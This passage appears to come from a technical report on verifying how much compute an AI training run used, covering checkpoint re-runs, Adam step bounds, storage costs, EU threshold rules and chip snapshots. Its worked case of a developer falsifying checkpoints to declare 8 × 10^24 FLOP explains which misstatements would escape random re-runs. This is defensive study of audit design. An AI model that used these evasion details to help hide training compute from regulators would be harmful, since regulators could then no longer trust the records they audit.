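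**Why a re-run exposes a larger batch.** Each update depends on the average gradient over the whole batch, so leaving out examples changes the average. In the two-weight example, suppose the real batch had a third example that the developer didn't record, with inputs 2 and 2 and correct answer 1. The model outputs 0.6 for it, an error of −0.4. Averaged over three examples, the gradients are −1.267 and −1.1, instead of −1.5 and −1.25. The developer's checkpoint therefore holds 0.6027 and −0.2340, but a verifier who repeats the step with the two declared examples gets 0.605 and −0.2325. The distance between the two results is 0.0028, nearly three times the example's tolerance of 0.001.

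*Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* notes that a developer can add undeclared text to the declared batches or put it into extra batches between them. In both cases, re-running the training on the declared data does not reproduce the recorded weights. If the developer hands over the complete batches, the re-run does reproduce them, but the verifier can then count all the tokens.

**Sequence length.** The formula doesn't account for how the developer divides a batch into sequences, but the number of attention comparisons depends on that division. Some older models store a separate row of weights for each position, so the size of that table gives the longest sequence they could handle. Llama 3 stores no such table because it encodes positions by a fixed calculation. For such models, the verifier has to take the length from the recorded batches, and a re-run with a different length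 would not match the original.

### Steps

The Adam optimizer keeps two running averages that start at zero and are too small at first, so it divides them by correction factors that depend on the step number. A checkpoint therefore usually includes a step counter, which a verifier can read from a single file.

The developer can also overwrite the step counter. The optimizer's correction factors are 1 − β₁^t and 1 − β₂^t, where t is the step number and β₁ and β₂ set how slowly the averages forget. Meta used 0.9 and 0.95 for its first Llama models, according to *LLaMA* (2023). With these settings, both factors round to 1 in 32-bit arithmetic after about 330 steps. A developer could then change the counter from 1,000,000 to 667,000 without changing a single bit of the next update, as long as nothing else in the code used the step number.

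The learning rate usually shows how far into training a checkpoint was saved. For Llama 3.1 405B, Meta raised it to 8 × 10^-5 over the first 8,000 steps, then lowered it along a cosine curve to a hundredth of that by step 1,200,000. A rate of about 4 × 10^-5 on the way down therefore places a checkpoint near the middle of the schedule. If two checkpoints are one step apart, the verifier can calculate the rate the developer used, because the weight change is the rate times a ratio of the optimizer's two stored averages, plus a small known amount for weight decay. If they are further apart, the verifier has to re-run the training between them. A developer that expects to under-claim could choose a constant rate, which doesn't show a checkpoint's position.

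The best evidence for the number of steps is an unbroken series of training segments from random initial weights to the released model, because re-running a segment confirms its length. Shavit notes that if the initial weights didn't have to be random, a developer could report one long run as several short ones, each of which might stay below a threshold.

Checking the final weights can also require an extra calculation. Meta made the final pre-trained version of Llama 3 by averaging several checkpoints from the last phase of the run. No training step produces that average, so the verifier has to repeat the averaging, and the developer has to keep all the checkpoints used in it.

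### How far an update can move a weight

Two checkpoints also give a minimum number of steps, because Adam limits how far any weight can move at once. For a single weight, with g the gradient at the current step and α the learning rate, the rule is:

- m ← β₁m + (1 − β₁)g
- v ← β₂v + (1 − β₂)g²
- weight ← weight − α × m / √v

This version leaves out the correction factors and a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. Because m and v come from the same gradients, the ratio m / √v is bounded. Kingma and Ba give the largest possible move as α when 1 − β₁ is no greater than √(1 − β₂), and as α(1 − β₁)/√(1 − β₂) otherwise. For β₁ = 0.9 and β₂ = 0.95, the limit is α.

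Kingma and Ba derive the second limit for a gradient that was zero at every earlier step, and in general they call the limit approximate. A verifier who wants to accuse someone needs a strict one. Counting back j steps from the present,

m = (1 − β₁) Σ β₁^j g₍ₜ₋ⱼ₎ and v = (1 − β₂) Σ β₂^j g²₍ₜ₋ⱼ₎.

Each term β₁^j g in the first sum equals (β₁/√β₂)^j times √β₂^j g. The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, which limits a sum of products by the sums of squares, then gives

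|m| / √v ≤ (1 − β₁) / √((1 − β₂)(1 − β₁²/β₂)),

provided that β₁² is less than β₂. With 0.9 and 0.95, the right-hand side is 1.165. A gradient that grows by about 5.6% at every step comes arbitrarily close to it, so the simpler limit of α can fail. With β₂ = 0.999, the default that Kingma and Ba recommend, the strict limit is 7.3α. The correction factors don't break it, although *AdamD* (2021) shows that they can make the first few updates larger than the learning rate calls for.

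Weight decay adds at most another 0.1α for weights no larger than 1, so no weight moves more than 1.265α in a step. At Llama 3's peak learning rate that is almost exactly 10^-4. The number of steps between two checkpoints is therefore at least

largest change in any weight ÷ 10^-4.

If the largest change in any weight over the whole run were 0.5, the run would have needed at least about 5,000 steps. Llama 3.1 405B took about 1.1 million. The bound is very weak because updates push a weight back and forth, and most of the movement cancels. If the gradients were pure noise, a typical weight would move only about α times the square root of the number of steps, or 0.08 in 1.1 million steps.

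The bound is more useful within one segment, where the developer has declared a small number of steps. In 100 steps, no weight can move more than 0.01. If a weight has moved 0.03, then either the segment had at least 300 steps or the developer misreported the learning rate or the update rule. The verifier only has to subtract one checkpoint from the next to find this, so it can check every segment. On the pure-noise assumption, about 16,000 undeclared steps would move even a typical weight past the limit, and the fastest-moving of several hundred billion weights would pass it much sooner.

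### A run declared at 8 × 10^24 FLOP

Suppose a developer trains a model with 200 billion parameters for 1 million steps, with batches of 10 million tokens. The formula gives 6 × 2 × 10^11 × 10^13 = 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP. To stay below the European threshold, the developer declares 8 × 10^24, two thirds of the true figure. It saves a checkpoint every 1,000 steps and has to make those files consistent with the false figure.

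| What the developer declares | What contradicts it |
|---|---|
| 133 billion parameters | The matrix sizes in any one checkpoint |
| Batches of 6.7 million tokens | A re-run of any segment, or a token count if the developer hands over the full batches |
| 667,000 steps, with the first third missing | The first checkpoint, which doesn't match the committed random seed |
| 667,000 steps, with the last third missing | The released model, which doesn't match the last checkpoint |
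| 667,000 steps, with the middle third missing | The two checkpoints on either side of the gap, and a re-run between them |
| 667,000 steps, with every segment shortened from 1,000 steps to 667 | A re-run of any segment |

Using short batches or shortening segments makes every segment false, so re-running one segment is enough to expose either practice if the tolerance is tight. Every segment would be just as false if both were misstated by 18% instead of one by a third, and Su and colleagues detected providers who skipped only a tenth of each batch.

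Removing the middle third of the run leaves a single false segment among 667. Re-running five segments chosen at random would find it less than 1% of the time. If the developer used a cosine schedule, the learning rate would drop from 75% to 25% of its peak across that segment. Some weights would also have changed too much, because the segment is declared as 1,000 steps but covers about 333,000. With the first Llama's Adam settings and pure-noise gradients, a typical weight's change over the segment would still be within the limit for 1,000 steps, but roughly 300 million of the 200 billion weights would exceed it. That number is a rough guide because real gradients are not pure noise. However, a single weight beyond the limit is enough to justify a re-run.

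The developer might acknowledge the first third but call it a separate run and count only the rest. European rules don't allow this. When a model is built by merging existing weights or starting from them, the European Commission (2025) counts the compute used to produce those weights toward the new model's total.

A model's performance is almost no help in checking how much compute was used to train it. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* suggests checking that the checkpoints follow the known relationship between compute and prediction error. In the fit by Kaplan and colleagues, error is proportional to compute to the power of −0.05, so 50% more compute lowers it by only 2%. Better data could easily have the same effect.

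The error in the false claim is also only slightly larger than the rules allow. Providers in the EU may estimate compute from chip use or from the model's architecture, with an error margin of 30%, according to PPC Land's *Commission releases AI Act guidelines and Meta won't sign code of practice*. Adding 30% to 8 × 10^24 gives 1.04 × 10^25. The true figure of 1.2 × 10^25 is outside that margin, but a developer that used 1.03 × 10^25 could declare 8 × 10^24 and be within the margin, even though its actual compute was over the threshold.

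### Operations that leave the weights unchanged

The formula counts every calculation once, but real runs repeat some of them. The repeated work has no effect on the checkpoints.

**Repeated forward passes.** The backward pass needs intermediate results from the forward pass. To save memory, many developers discard some of these results and recalculate them, a technique called activation checkpointing, which is unrelated to saved weight checkpoints. Repeating the whole forward pass adds two operations per weight and token, raising the factor from 6 to 8. A run estimated at 8 × 10^24 FLOP with the factor 6 would then take 1.07 × 10^25 operations on the chips and cross the European threshold. For its first Llama models, Meta kept the intermediate results that took a lot of computation. It trained Llama 3 on sequences of 8,192 tokens without recalculating any.

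A re-run can't reveal this repetition, because the repeated calculation gives the same numbers as the first. The verifier might find it in the training code or settings, but in the time-stamps it would only look like slower chips. A rule with a FLOP threshold therefore has to state whether repeated passes count.

When a training run fails, the developer repeats the steps since the last checkpoint. Meta counted 466 interruptions in 54 days of training Llama 3.1 405B, or one every 2.8 hours on average. Most came from hardware faults, and 47 were planned. Meta spent more than 90% of the elapsed time on useful training, so repeated steps can't have added more than about 11% to the compute. They probably added much less, since restarting takes time too.

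When a run restarts from a checkpoint after a failure, only the second attempt at the repeated steps survives in the record. Restarts also make it harder to detect hidden work from time-stamps, because a segment with a failure takes longer than its neighbours. An honest developer needs a log of its failures to explain the delays, and a verifier would want to compare that log with the data centre's maintenance records.

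**Discarded steps.** Sometimes a model's error suddenly jumps during training. Engineers may then return to an earlier checkpoint, discard everything after it and continue with different settings. Some training code also skips an update when the gradient looks abnormal, after the chips have already processed that batch. Meta saw few error spikes when training Llama 3.1 405B and never had to intervene. In a less stable run, engineers could discard days of training, which would not appear in the chain of checkpoints from the initial weights to the released model.

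Training steps on an abandoned branch may not count towards a legal threshold. The European Commission tells providers to include all compute that contributed to the model's capabilities, but exempts purely diagnostic work such as evaluations. An abandoned branch contributed nothing to the final weights, although the engineers may have learned from it which settings to avoid. A verifier that wants to examine the branch has to ask for its checkpoints and logs before the developer deletes them.

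## How much storage it takes and what it costs

According to Shavit, keeping a training record has three running costs: pausing the run to save files, storing the files until someone inspects them, and re-running parts of the training. Shavit expects these costs to grow in line with a developer's total compute, and thinks companies would accept a 1% overhead far more readily than a 20% one. For a model the size of Llama 3.1 405B, keeping every checkpoint and re-running enough segments would add roughly 8 to 16% to the cost of the run. Deleting most checkpoints during the run would cut this to about 1.4%, but nobody could run new checks later.

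### File sizes

Developers usually release finished weights as 16-bit numbers, which take 2 bytes each. During training they normally keep a more precise 32-bit copy, because many updates are too small to change a 16-bit number. The Adam optimizer's two running averages usually take another 4 bytes each per parameter. A checkpoint from which a verifier can resume training therefore needs 12 bytes per parameter, six times as much as the released model.

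| Files | 405 billion parameters | 1 trillion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Weights only, 16-bit | 0.81 TB | 2 TB |
| Weights and optimizer state, 32-bit | 4.9 TB | 12 TB |
| Training text, 4 bytes per token | 62 TB | 120 TB |
| 3,000 full checkpoints | 15 PB | 36 PB |
| 30,000 full checkpoints | 146 PB | 360 PB |

A petabyte (PB) is 1,000 terabytes. The left column is based on Llama 3.1 405B's 15.6 trillion training tokens, and the right column on an assumed 30 trillion for a large model of 2026. Four bytes per token is more than needed, because 17 bits are enough to number Llama's 128,000 vocabulary entries. At 17 bits per token, Llama's training text would fit into 33 TB.

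Llama's training text, stored as tokens, takes up less than 0.5% of the space of 3,000 checkpoints, so copyright and privacy are much better reasons for a developer to delete it than saving storage. A log of the text that a model writes during reinforcement learning needs about twice as much space per token because it also holds each token's probability. Images and video would need far more space than text.

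Mixture-of-experts models have unusually large records for the compute they use, because checkpoint size depends on all the parameters while compute depends only on the active ones. A model like Kimi K2, with 1 trillion parameters and 32 billion of them active, would need about a thirteenth of Llama 3.1 405B's compute to train on the same number of tokens. Each full checkpoint would be two and a half times as large, so the same number of checkpoints would take up 31 times as much storage per FLOP. Shavit's expectation that costs follow total compute doesn't hold for such models.

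### Storage against re-running

Suppose the developer divides its run into m segments and saves a full checkpoint of size S at the end of each. The verifier re-runs k of them. Then

storage ≈ m × S, and the share of the run repeated = k / m.

Storage multiplied by the verifier's compute equals k × S, whatever m is, so halving the storage doubles the compute the verifier needs. If 1% of a developer's segments are false, a 95% chance of catching the developer takes 299 draws (k). With S at 4.86 TB, the product is then about 1.45 PB.

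| Segments | Length of a segment | Storage | Share of the run repeated | Time to repeat it on 1,000 H100s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3,000 | about 370 steps, or 32 minutes | 15 PB | 10% | 110 days |
| 30,000 | about 37 steps, or 3 minutes | 146 PB | 1% | 11 days |

The lengths assume a 67-day run, the duration implied by Meta's reported chip speed. Meta's report on Llama 3 describes a 240 PB storage system for the training cluster. Keeping 3,000 checkpoints would fill 6% of it, and keeping 30,000 would fill 61%.

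The product is proportional to k, so it depends mostly on the kind of cheating the verifier wants to catch. If a developer has falsified half its segments, five random draws are enough for a 95% chance of finding one. The product then falls to 24 TB, and storing 500 checkpoints (2.4 PB) would limit re-runs to 1% of the training run. Finding a single false segment by random draws would take far too much computation at any value of m.

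Very short segments also slow verification, because the verifier has to load and check a new set of files for each one. Su and colleagues modelled a million-step run in which a committee re-ran 5% of the training. Verification took 337 hours with segments of one step, 7.7 hours with 100 and 4.6 hours with 2,000. The provider's storage fell from about 100 TB with one-step segments to 50 GB with 2,000-step segments. These files are small because the run updated few weights and kept no optimizer state.

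Longer segments make cheating easier if the verifier accepts weights that match within a tolerance. In the simulated attacks on Qwen3-4B described earlier, 10% of attempts passed the weight-distance check with 50-step segments and 31% passed with 400-step segments. Llama's 370-step segments would therefore need exactly repeatable training or the gradient test.

### Regenerating the states between checkpoints

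A developer can hash the state at every segment boundary but keep only some of the checkpoints. If the segment drawn has no saved starting point, the developer retrains from the nearest earlier checkpoint to the start of that segment. The developer then gives the resulting state to the verifier, who checks it against the committed hash.

*Trusting What You Cannot See* uses this method in AFTUNE, a system for customers who pay a cloud company to adapt a model whose weights they aren't allowed to see. The checks run on the company's machines inside a trusted execution environment, a protected part of a processor whose contents the company can't read or change. In the tests this environment had 16 GB of memory, too little for a whole large model. AFTUNE therefore divides training into blocks, each covering a few layers over a few steps, and the company stores the values that pass into and out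 of each block.

With Llama 3.1 8B, blocks of four layers and eight steps, and a checkpoint at every eighth boundary, the record took 146 GB for 2,048 training examples. Regenerating a missing state took at most 15 seconds, and checking a block took 48 seconds. Training took 21% longer than without the record, mostly because the chips had to stop and compute hashes. With AdamW, storage rose to 207 GB and the extra training time to 33%. The relative overhead was lower for larger models, but the largest one tested had 14 billion parameters.

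Most of AFTUNE's storage holds the values passed between blocks of layers, which can't scale to a frontier run. Each token in Llama 3.1 405B has 16,384 numbers at every layer boundary, and AFTUNE stores these and their gradients at each block boundary. At 16 bits each, that is 65.5 KB per token per boundary, or about 1 exabyte (1,000 PB) per boundary for 15.6 trillion tokens. Blocks of four layers would have 33 boundaries, for a total of 34 exabytes. A verifier with enough memory to re-run the whole model doesn't need these values, so only the sparse checkpoints are useful for a large compute audit.

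Saving checkpoints less often takes less storage, but the developer then has to repeat more training steps to check a given one. Xia and colleagues worked this out for a fine-tuning run of 200 steps. With a checkpoint every 10 steps, reaching and repeating a random step takes 5.5 steps on average, and the files take up 0.77 GiB. With a checkpoint every 100 steps, it takes 50.5 steps and the files take up 0.11 GiB. The average number of steps is about half the gap between checkpoints, plus the step being checked.

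Suppose the developer of a 405-billion-parameter model hashes the state at 30,000 boundaries and keeps every tenth checkpoint. This takes 15 PB of storage, the same as with 3,000 long segments. The verifier draws 299 segments and repeats them, which is 1% of the run. For each draw, the developer regenerates 4.5 segments on average, or 4.5% of the run across all draws. Together they repeat 5.5% of the run, compared with 10% for the same storage without regeneration, and the developer, which already has a suitable cluster, does most of the work.

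The regenerated state must be identical to the original, bit for bit, to match its hash. The developer therefore has to train repeatably from the start, which slowed training by 1.6 to 8.2% in the Llama test described earlier. Layers without a repeatable version need a saved state at every boundary, so AFTUNE puts them in blocks of their own. If a chip error occurred during the original run, the developer can't reproduce it when regenerating the state, and would have to show where the two versions diverge or lose the segment as evidence.

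### A rolling window of recent steps

Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues suggest that the developer keep the weights from each of the last 100 training steps and delete older ones. For a 405-billion-parameter model with 16-bit weights, that takes 81 TB. If a verifier asks about one of those steps, the developer can answer quickly by loading the weights and repeating the calculation, without retraining anything. The researchers estimate that this storage costs less than 0.1% of a $100 million training run. That limit allows up to $1,200 per terabyte, which should be enough even for fast flash storage after the price rises of 2026.

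At Llama's pace of about 5.3 seconds per step, 100 steps last less than nine minutes. The verifier has to choose a step and send its request in that time, or the evidence is lost. A window of one day would need about 16,400 copies of the weights, or 13 PB, nearly as much as 3,000 full checkpoints. The copies also leave out the optimizer state, which is needed to repeat the update as well as the calculation that leads up to it. Including that state at 32 bits would raise the 100-step window to about 490 TB.

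Saving an 810 GB copy to the window every 5.3 seconds means writing about 150 GB per second for the whole run. That is about 8% of the 2 TB per second that Meta's storage system can sustain.

The window covers only the recent past. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues say that for a run to be checked after it has finished, the developer must either keep everything or regenerate old steps from permanent checkpoints, the optimizer state, the position in the data and the random seeds. The window suits a verifier who follows a run live, and a few thousand permanent checkpoints would be enough to answer later questions.

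### Deleting checkpoints after each draw

Storage falls much further if the verifier draws segments during training and the developer then deletes the checkpoints that the draw didn't pick, as in *SciCheck*. A language model that reads most of its text once has no epochs to serve as deadlines, but the developer can divide the run into windows of equal length. For example, a run of 30,000 segments could be divided into 100 windows of about 16 hours, each with 300 checkpoints that take up 1.5 PB. If the verifier draws 299 segments over the whole run, the checkpoints at the start and end of each add up to 2.9 PB. Peak storage is then 4.4 PB, compared with 146 PB for keeping every checkpoint, and the verifier still repeats only 1% of the training. If the verifier re-runs each segment as soon as it draws it, the developer can delete those checkpoints too, and the peak stays close to 1.5 PB.

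In this scheme, storage no longer depends on the number of segments, except through the current window. But only 299 short stretches of the run remain for later checks. Before each deadline, the verifier also has to look for suspiciously large weight changes and long time gaps, since it can't re-run a segment once its checkpoints are gone. The developer could do part of this work by storing how much each layer's weights changed in each segment, which takes almost no space.

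### Compression and lower precision

Ordinary lossless compression helps only modestly, because the last digits of trained weights look almost random. Rounding the weights saves more space, but a verifier who re-runs training from rounded weights ends up with slightly different weights from the developer's, so an exact comparison fails. The developer can avoid this by rounding its own working copy at every save and continuing training from the rounded weights, so that both sides start each segment from the same state.

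Rounding the weights in this way would damage the training. In the most common 16-bit format, numbers near 0.01 are spaced about 0.00006 apart. Late in Llama's run, when the learning rate was a hundredth of its peak, a weight could move at most about 0.00004 in 37 training steps. Rounding every 37 steps would erase many of these changes and exaggerate others.

The optimizer state tolerates rounding better than the weights do. With Adam's decay rates set to 0.9 and 0.95, an error in the running averages fades within a few dozen steps, although any small deviation it caused in the weights remains. Storing the weights at 32 bits and the two averages at 16 would cut a checkpoint from 4.9 to 3.2 TB. Nobody seems to have tested at frontier scale whether this affects model quality, and a developer would want to know before changing a $100 million run.

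A developer could also save only the changes since the last checkpoint. *LayerCheck* (2026) reduces the data saved by storing layers separately and tracking how far each one drifts between steps. It is designed for quick recovery from failures. For an audit, the developer would also have to restore every layer exactly as it stood at the same step. If one set of saved changes were lost, all later states that depend on it would be unrecoverable.

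### Prices

Large hard disks cost roughly $15 to $20 per terabyte in 2025, and prices have risen since. The estimates here use $40 per terabyte for the disk and $100 per usable terabyte in total, which includes spare copies, servers and several years of electricity. Amazon has for years listed its cheapest archive service at about $1 per terabyte per month, while its standard storage service has cost about $21 at this scale.

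| Files for a 405-billion-parameter model | Own disks | Archive service, one year | Standard cloud service, one year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training text, 62 TB | $6,000 | $750 | $16,000 |
| 3,000 checkpoints, 15 PB | $1.5 million | $170,000 | $3.7 million |
| 30,000 checkpoints, 146 PB | $15 million | $1.7 million | $37 million |

Archive services take hours or days to return a file and charge for reading it. They still suit an audit, which can tolerate the delay and needs only a few percent of the files. Reading back the checkpoints for 299 segments would cost tens of thousands of dollars at most.

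The total cost has to include the computation that the verifier and the developer repeat. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues cite published estimates that a training run like Llama 3.1 405B's costs $60 million to $120 million, so $100 million is a reasonable round figure.

| How the developer keeps checkpoints | Peak storage | Cost of disks | Training repeated | Total as a share of the run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
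| 3,000, all kept | 15 PB | $1.5 million | 10% | 11% |
| 30,000, all kept | 146 PB | $15 million | 1% | 16% |
| 7,800, all kept | 38 PB | $3.8 million | 3.8% | 7.6% |
| 30,000 hashed, every tenth kept | 15 PB | $1.5 million | 5.5% | 7% |
| 30,000, most deleted after each draw | 4.4 PB | $0.4 million | 1% | 1.4% |

The figure of 7,800 is the cheapest number of checkpoints if the developer keeps them all. With p for the price of a terabyte and C for the cost of the run, the total is

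m × S × p + k × C / m,

which is smallest when the two terms are equal, at m = √(k × C / (S × p)). The minimum is 2 × √(k × C × S × p). Because of the square root, doubling the price of storage raises the minimum by only 41%, so the 2026 price rises matter less than they might seem to. With a year of archive storage at $12 per terabyte, the best choice is about 23,000 checkpoints and the total falls to 2.6% of the run. Five draws instead of 299, on the developer's own disks, would bring it down to 1%.

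Choosing the number of checkpoints that minimizes total cost assumes that someone considers the cost of both storage and re-runs. In practice, the developer pays for storage and the verifier pays for re-runs, unless a law requires otherwise. A regulator with few chips would therefore prefer 30,000 checkpoints, and a developer would prefer 500.

Storage costs much more relative to training for mixture-of-experts models. At the same price per FLOP, training a model like Kimi K2 on as many tokens as Llama would cost about $8 million. Keeping 3,000 of its checkpoints on disk would cost $3.6 million, or 45% of the run. Keeping about 1,400 would minimize the combined cost of storage and re-runs, but the two together would still add 43% to the cost of the run. Deleting most checkpoints after each draw would reduce storage to about 14%. For these models, a verifier has to accept fewer draws or rely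 on archive storage and regenerated states.

### Time lost to saving

Frequent saving to slow storage can badly delay training. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to reinforcement learning for language models, describes a save of about 770 seconds that stretched a training step from 735 to 965 seconds. It also reports that a 152 GB model took about 50 minutes to save to network storage that wrote at about 50 MB per second. At that speed, one full checkpoint of Llama 3.1 405B would take 27 hours. The guide recommends writing first to a fast disk inside the machine, then copying the file to network storage in the background.

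A frontier cluster has much faster storage and divides the work among many machines. At Meta's sustained speed of 2 TB per second, saving a 4.9 TB checkpoint takes about 2.4 seconds. If the whole run stopped for each save, 3,000 saves would take two hours and 30,000 would take 20 hours, or 1.3% of the 67 days. The chips don't have to wait that long, because a checkpoint spread over 16,384 chips is only about 300 MB per chip, and each chip can copy its share into its host machine's memory in a fraction of a second. Training can then continue while the host writes the copy to disk.

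Xia and colleagues tested background writing on much smaller files, of a few dozen megabytes, and found that it cut the pause for each checkpoint from about 184 to 5.5 milliseconds. They estimated that in a run with 7 billion parameters, writing the files would take up 4.8% of the time with a save at every step and just under 1% with a save at every fifth step. They chose every fifth step because longer gaps nearly doubled the amount of re-running. In *LayerCheck*, saving at every step lengthened the training of small models by 11.7 to 20%, and older methods lengthened it more. An audit of a run like Llama's needs a save only every 37 to 370 steps, so these percentages overstate how much it would slow training.

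Hashing adds to the time, and *Verde*'s tests showed that it is slow on an ordinary processor. AFTUNE splits each block of numbers into small chunks, hashes the chunks in parallel on the graphics chips, and then combines the results by hashing them into a single hash. With 300 MB per chip and a save every few minutes, this should add little time.

The chip snapshots that Shavit proposes are even smaller, but they interrupt the run at random moments. In Shavit's example, each chip takes one snapshot every ten days on average. With 16,384 chips, that is one snapshot about every 53 seconds, or 110,000 over the run. A chip's share of Llama's 16-bit weights is about 50 MB, so the snapshots total 5.4 TB. Thousands of synchronised chips may have to wait while one copies its memory. The wait should be short for 50 MB, but the copying software would have to be very reliable to run 110,000 times without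 causing a failure.

### What developers already keep

Developers have good reason to save checkpoints often even without audits. If each save stops the run for δ seconds and a failure occurs every M seconds on average, a run that saves every T seconds loses a share δ/T of its time to saving and about T/(2M) to repeated work. The total loss is smallest when T = √(2δM). Training of Llama 3.1 405B was interrupted every 2.8 hours on average, so if each save took 2.4 seconds, the best interval would be about 220 seconds, or 42 steps. Saving that often for 67 days would produce about 26,000 checkpoints, nearly as many as the finer of the two audit plans needs.

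An audit therefore requires developers to keep checkpoints that they may already write but usually overwrite. *What Broke & Why* recommends a setting that keeps only the two most recent checkpoints. The leading companies don't publish how many they keep from their largest runs.

Donaghy and colleagues list OLMo, Apertus, Marin and Pythia as models published with their weights, training data and recipe. Pythia's makers also published the weights from every 1,000th step, which divides each run into 143 segments. Open-1B has 1.6 billion parameters. At 12 bytes per parameter, its roughly 810 checkpoints would take up about 16 TB, ten times as much as the 400 billion tokens of its training text. That fits on one large disk, so storage is no obstacle for a model of this size.

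Old checkpoints can also be useful to the developer. *What Broke & Why* attributes 22 of its findings to re-examining existing checkpoints and logs, with no new training. Such research gives a developer a reason to keep a few hundred checkpoints from a large run. If a run is divided into 300 segments, rerunning five chosen at random would repeat 1.7% of the training, while rerunning 299 would repeat nearly all of it.

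## Computation that never enters the record

Even if a developer keeps every checkpoint and all the data from a run, the verifier learns only about that run. According to *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, the verifier has to establish that the developer describes its declared work accurately and that this work follows the rules. Separately, the verifier has to establish that there is no undeclared work on either declared or hidden computer clusters. *Training Compute Thresholds*, a 2025 study by Erben, Negele and colleagues for the European Commission's research centre, also treats these as separate problems.

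Checkpoints and training data help only with the first, since a second model trained on the same cluster leaves no trace in them.

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* assumes that a developer who wants to cheat will do so wherever detection is least likely, so the whole system is about as strong as its weakest part. Small violations of both kinds could also add up to a large one, so the report suggests setting the threshold for each part at half the overall limit.

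### Work that feeds a model from outside its run

Some computation is missing from the record for ordinary reasons. Developers often train a small model on the outputs of a larger one, called the teacher, in a method known as distillation. The small model's checkpoints show its own training but not the teacher's. The record may also omit many answers that the teacher generated and the developer rejected, as well as several runs that engineers abandoned before one worked.

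Whether an omission makes the developer's claim false depends on what the law counts. For the 10^25 FLOP threshold, the European Commission's guidelines of July 2025 give these examples:

| Work outside the run | Counts towards the threshold? |
|---|---|
| Generating training data that the developer keeps private, including rejected samples | Yes |
| Generating data that is publicly accessible | No |
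| Training the teacher model used in distillation | No |
| Training auxiliary models, such as one that scores answers | No |
| Training weights that the developer merged into the model or started from | Yes |
| Experiments that helped only through what people learned from them | No |
| Evaluations and safety testing | No |

The rule on rejected samples can decide whether a model crosses the threshold. Suppose a developer trains a 70-billion-parameter model on 15 trillion tokens, which takes 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP by the usual formula. A 400-billion-parameter teacher model wrote 2 trillion of those tokens. Generating text needs only the forward pass, at about two operations per parameter per token, so this adds 1.6 × 10^24 FLOP. The total is 7.9 × 10^24 FLOP, below the threshold. If the developer kept only one in four of the teacher's answers, generating them all took 6.4 × 10^24 FLOP, and counting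 the rejected ones raises the total to 1.27 × 10^25 FLOP, above the threshold.

The retained data is identical in both cases, so the verifier needs a log of the rejected tokens or someone else's record of the teacher's use. The guidelines exempt the teacher's own training, even if the teacher is an earlier version of the same model. That training might have taken 4 × 10^25 FLOP, several times the total for the small model.

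The guidelines' annex on training compute doesn't mention reinforcement learning episodes, but the answers that a model writes for its own training are private generated data, so the compute used to generate them should count. Generating the answers can take more compute than training on them. If the developer uses one answer in four, generation takes eight operations per parameter for every six in training, and the recorded updates account for only 43% of the total. Erben and colleagues note that newer methods, such as having a model practise against itself, rely heavily on this kind of generation.

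The guidelines exempt most abandoned runs as experiments, unless the developer reuses their weights. Providers need not count forward passes they repeat to save memory, but they must count all operations equally, regardless of number format. The Commission says its list of exemptions may change as the technology develops.

### Accounting for every chip-hour

Exempt work still matters to a verifier looking for undeclared runs, because a chip running an experiment looks much like a chip training a hidden model. Companies do a lot of this work. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that OpenAI split its 2025 compute roughly evenly between research and serving users. In 2024, most of its research compute went to experiments rather than the final training runs of released models, and Epoch AI sees the same pattern at other companies. If those proportions still hold,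 complete training records for every released model would account for less than a quarter of the compute used.

Scher and Thiergart describe a method they call compute accounting, which addresses unrecorded computation. A data centre keeps a register of everything its chips do, and the verifier checks the entries, partly by re-running samples. The data centre then argues that too few unexplained chip-hours remain for a forbidden training run.

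Ruling out a hidden training run gets harder as fleets grow. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI had 1.74 million H100-equivalents of compute at the end of 2025, with a range of 1.25 to 2.19 million. An H100-equivalent is the computing power of one Nvidia H100, whatever chips provide it. At half of peak speed, that fleet would perform 10^25 FLOP in a little over three hours, or 0.04% of a year. To rule out a single hidden run of that size over a year, OpenAI would have to account for 99.96% of its chip time. A run of 10^26 FLOP would take about 32 hours, so OpenAI would still have to account for more than 99.6%.

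*Verifying International Agreements on AI* aims only to detect work that occupies thousands of chips for several months. Five thousand H100s running at half speed for three months perform about 2 × 10^25 FLOP, so the European threshold of 10^25 FLOP is near the bottom of the range that the report describes as practical to check.

Cloud companies hold records that the developer didn't write. According to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners*, OpenAI and Anthropic rent the vast majority of the chips they use, OpenAI mainly from Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave, and Anthropic mainly from Amazon and Google. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) proposes that providers report each customer's compute to the US Commerce Department or accredited auditors twice a year, calculated as

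compute = peak speed × utilisation × active seconds × number of chips.

Allocation logs, billing records and usage data would support the figures. Providers would also need a way to share information, because a customer can split its work among several of them.

If a customer rents 10,000 H100s for 60 days, the formula gives 2.6 × 10^25 FLOP at 50% utilisation and 5.2 × 10^25 at 100%. The provider knows the number of chips and the dates from its invoices, but it needs usage data to choose between these figures. Even with that data, the total includes everything the customer did on the chips, including experiments and serving users. The provider can use the calculation to show that a small customer had too little compute for a run above a threshold, but not to show this for a customer with more than a million chips.

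Billing records are weaker evidence for companies that own their chips, such as Google and Meta, because the records come from inside the same corporate group. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, considers cloud records usable now, but found that the EU, the US and the UK all lacked an independent technical method for checking the compute figures developers report.

### Chip snapshots

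For Shavit's chip snapshots, a chip's firmware, the built-in software that controls it, would pause the chip at random moments to copy and hash its share of the weights. The chip would then either store the hash in memory that only the firmware can change, or sign it, send it to a server the verifier trusts, and wait for a reply before resuming work.

Inspectors later visit a random sample of chips, or have the chips brought to a neutral site. They confirm each chip's serial number, read the hashes and look for signs of physical tampering. The developer must then match every hash to a training record that meets the Proof-of-Training-Transcript standard. A hidden run leaves evidence on every chip that took a snapshot during it, and the verifier needs to find only one of those chips.

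Shavit calculates how many chips to inspect. Let H be the size of the run in FLOP, T its length in days, C the number of chips the developer owns, and a the number of operations a chip can perform in a day. Each chip takes f snapshots a day on average, and the verifier does a round of inspections every Tₘ days.

1. The run needs at least H / (aT) chips, so a randomly chosen chip took part with probability H / (aTC).
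2. A chip has taken at least one snapshot during a round with probability 1 − e^(−fTₘ).
3. The product of these two, q, is the chance that a single inspection finds a snapshot of the run.
4. With s inspections per round and T / Tₘ rounds, the verifier misses the run with probability (1 − q)^(sT/Tₘ).

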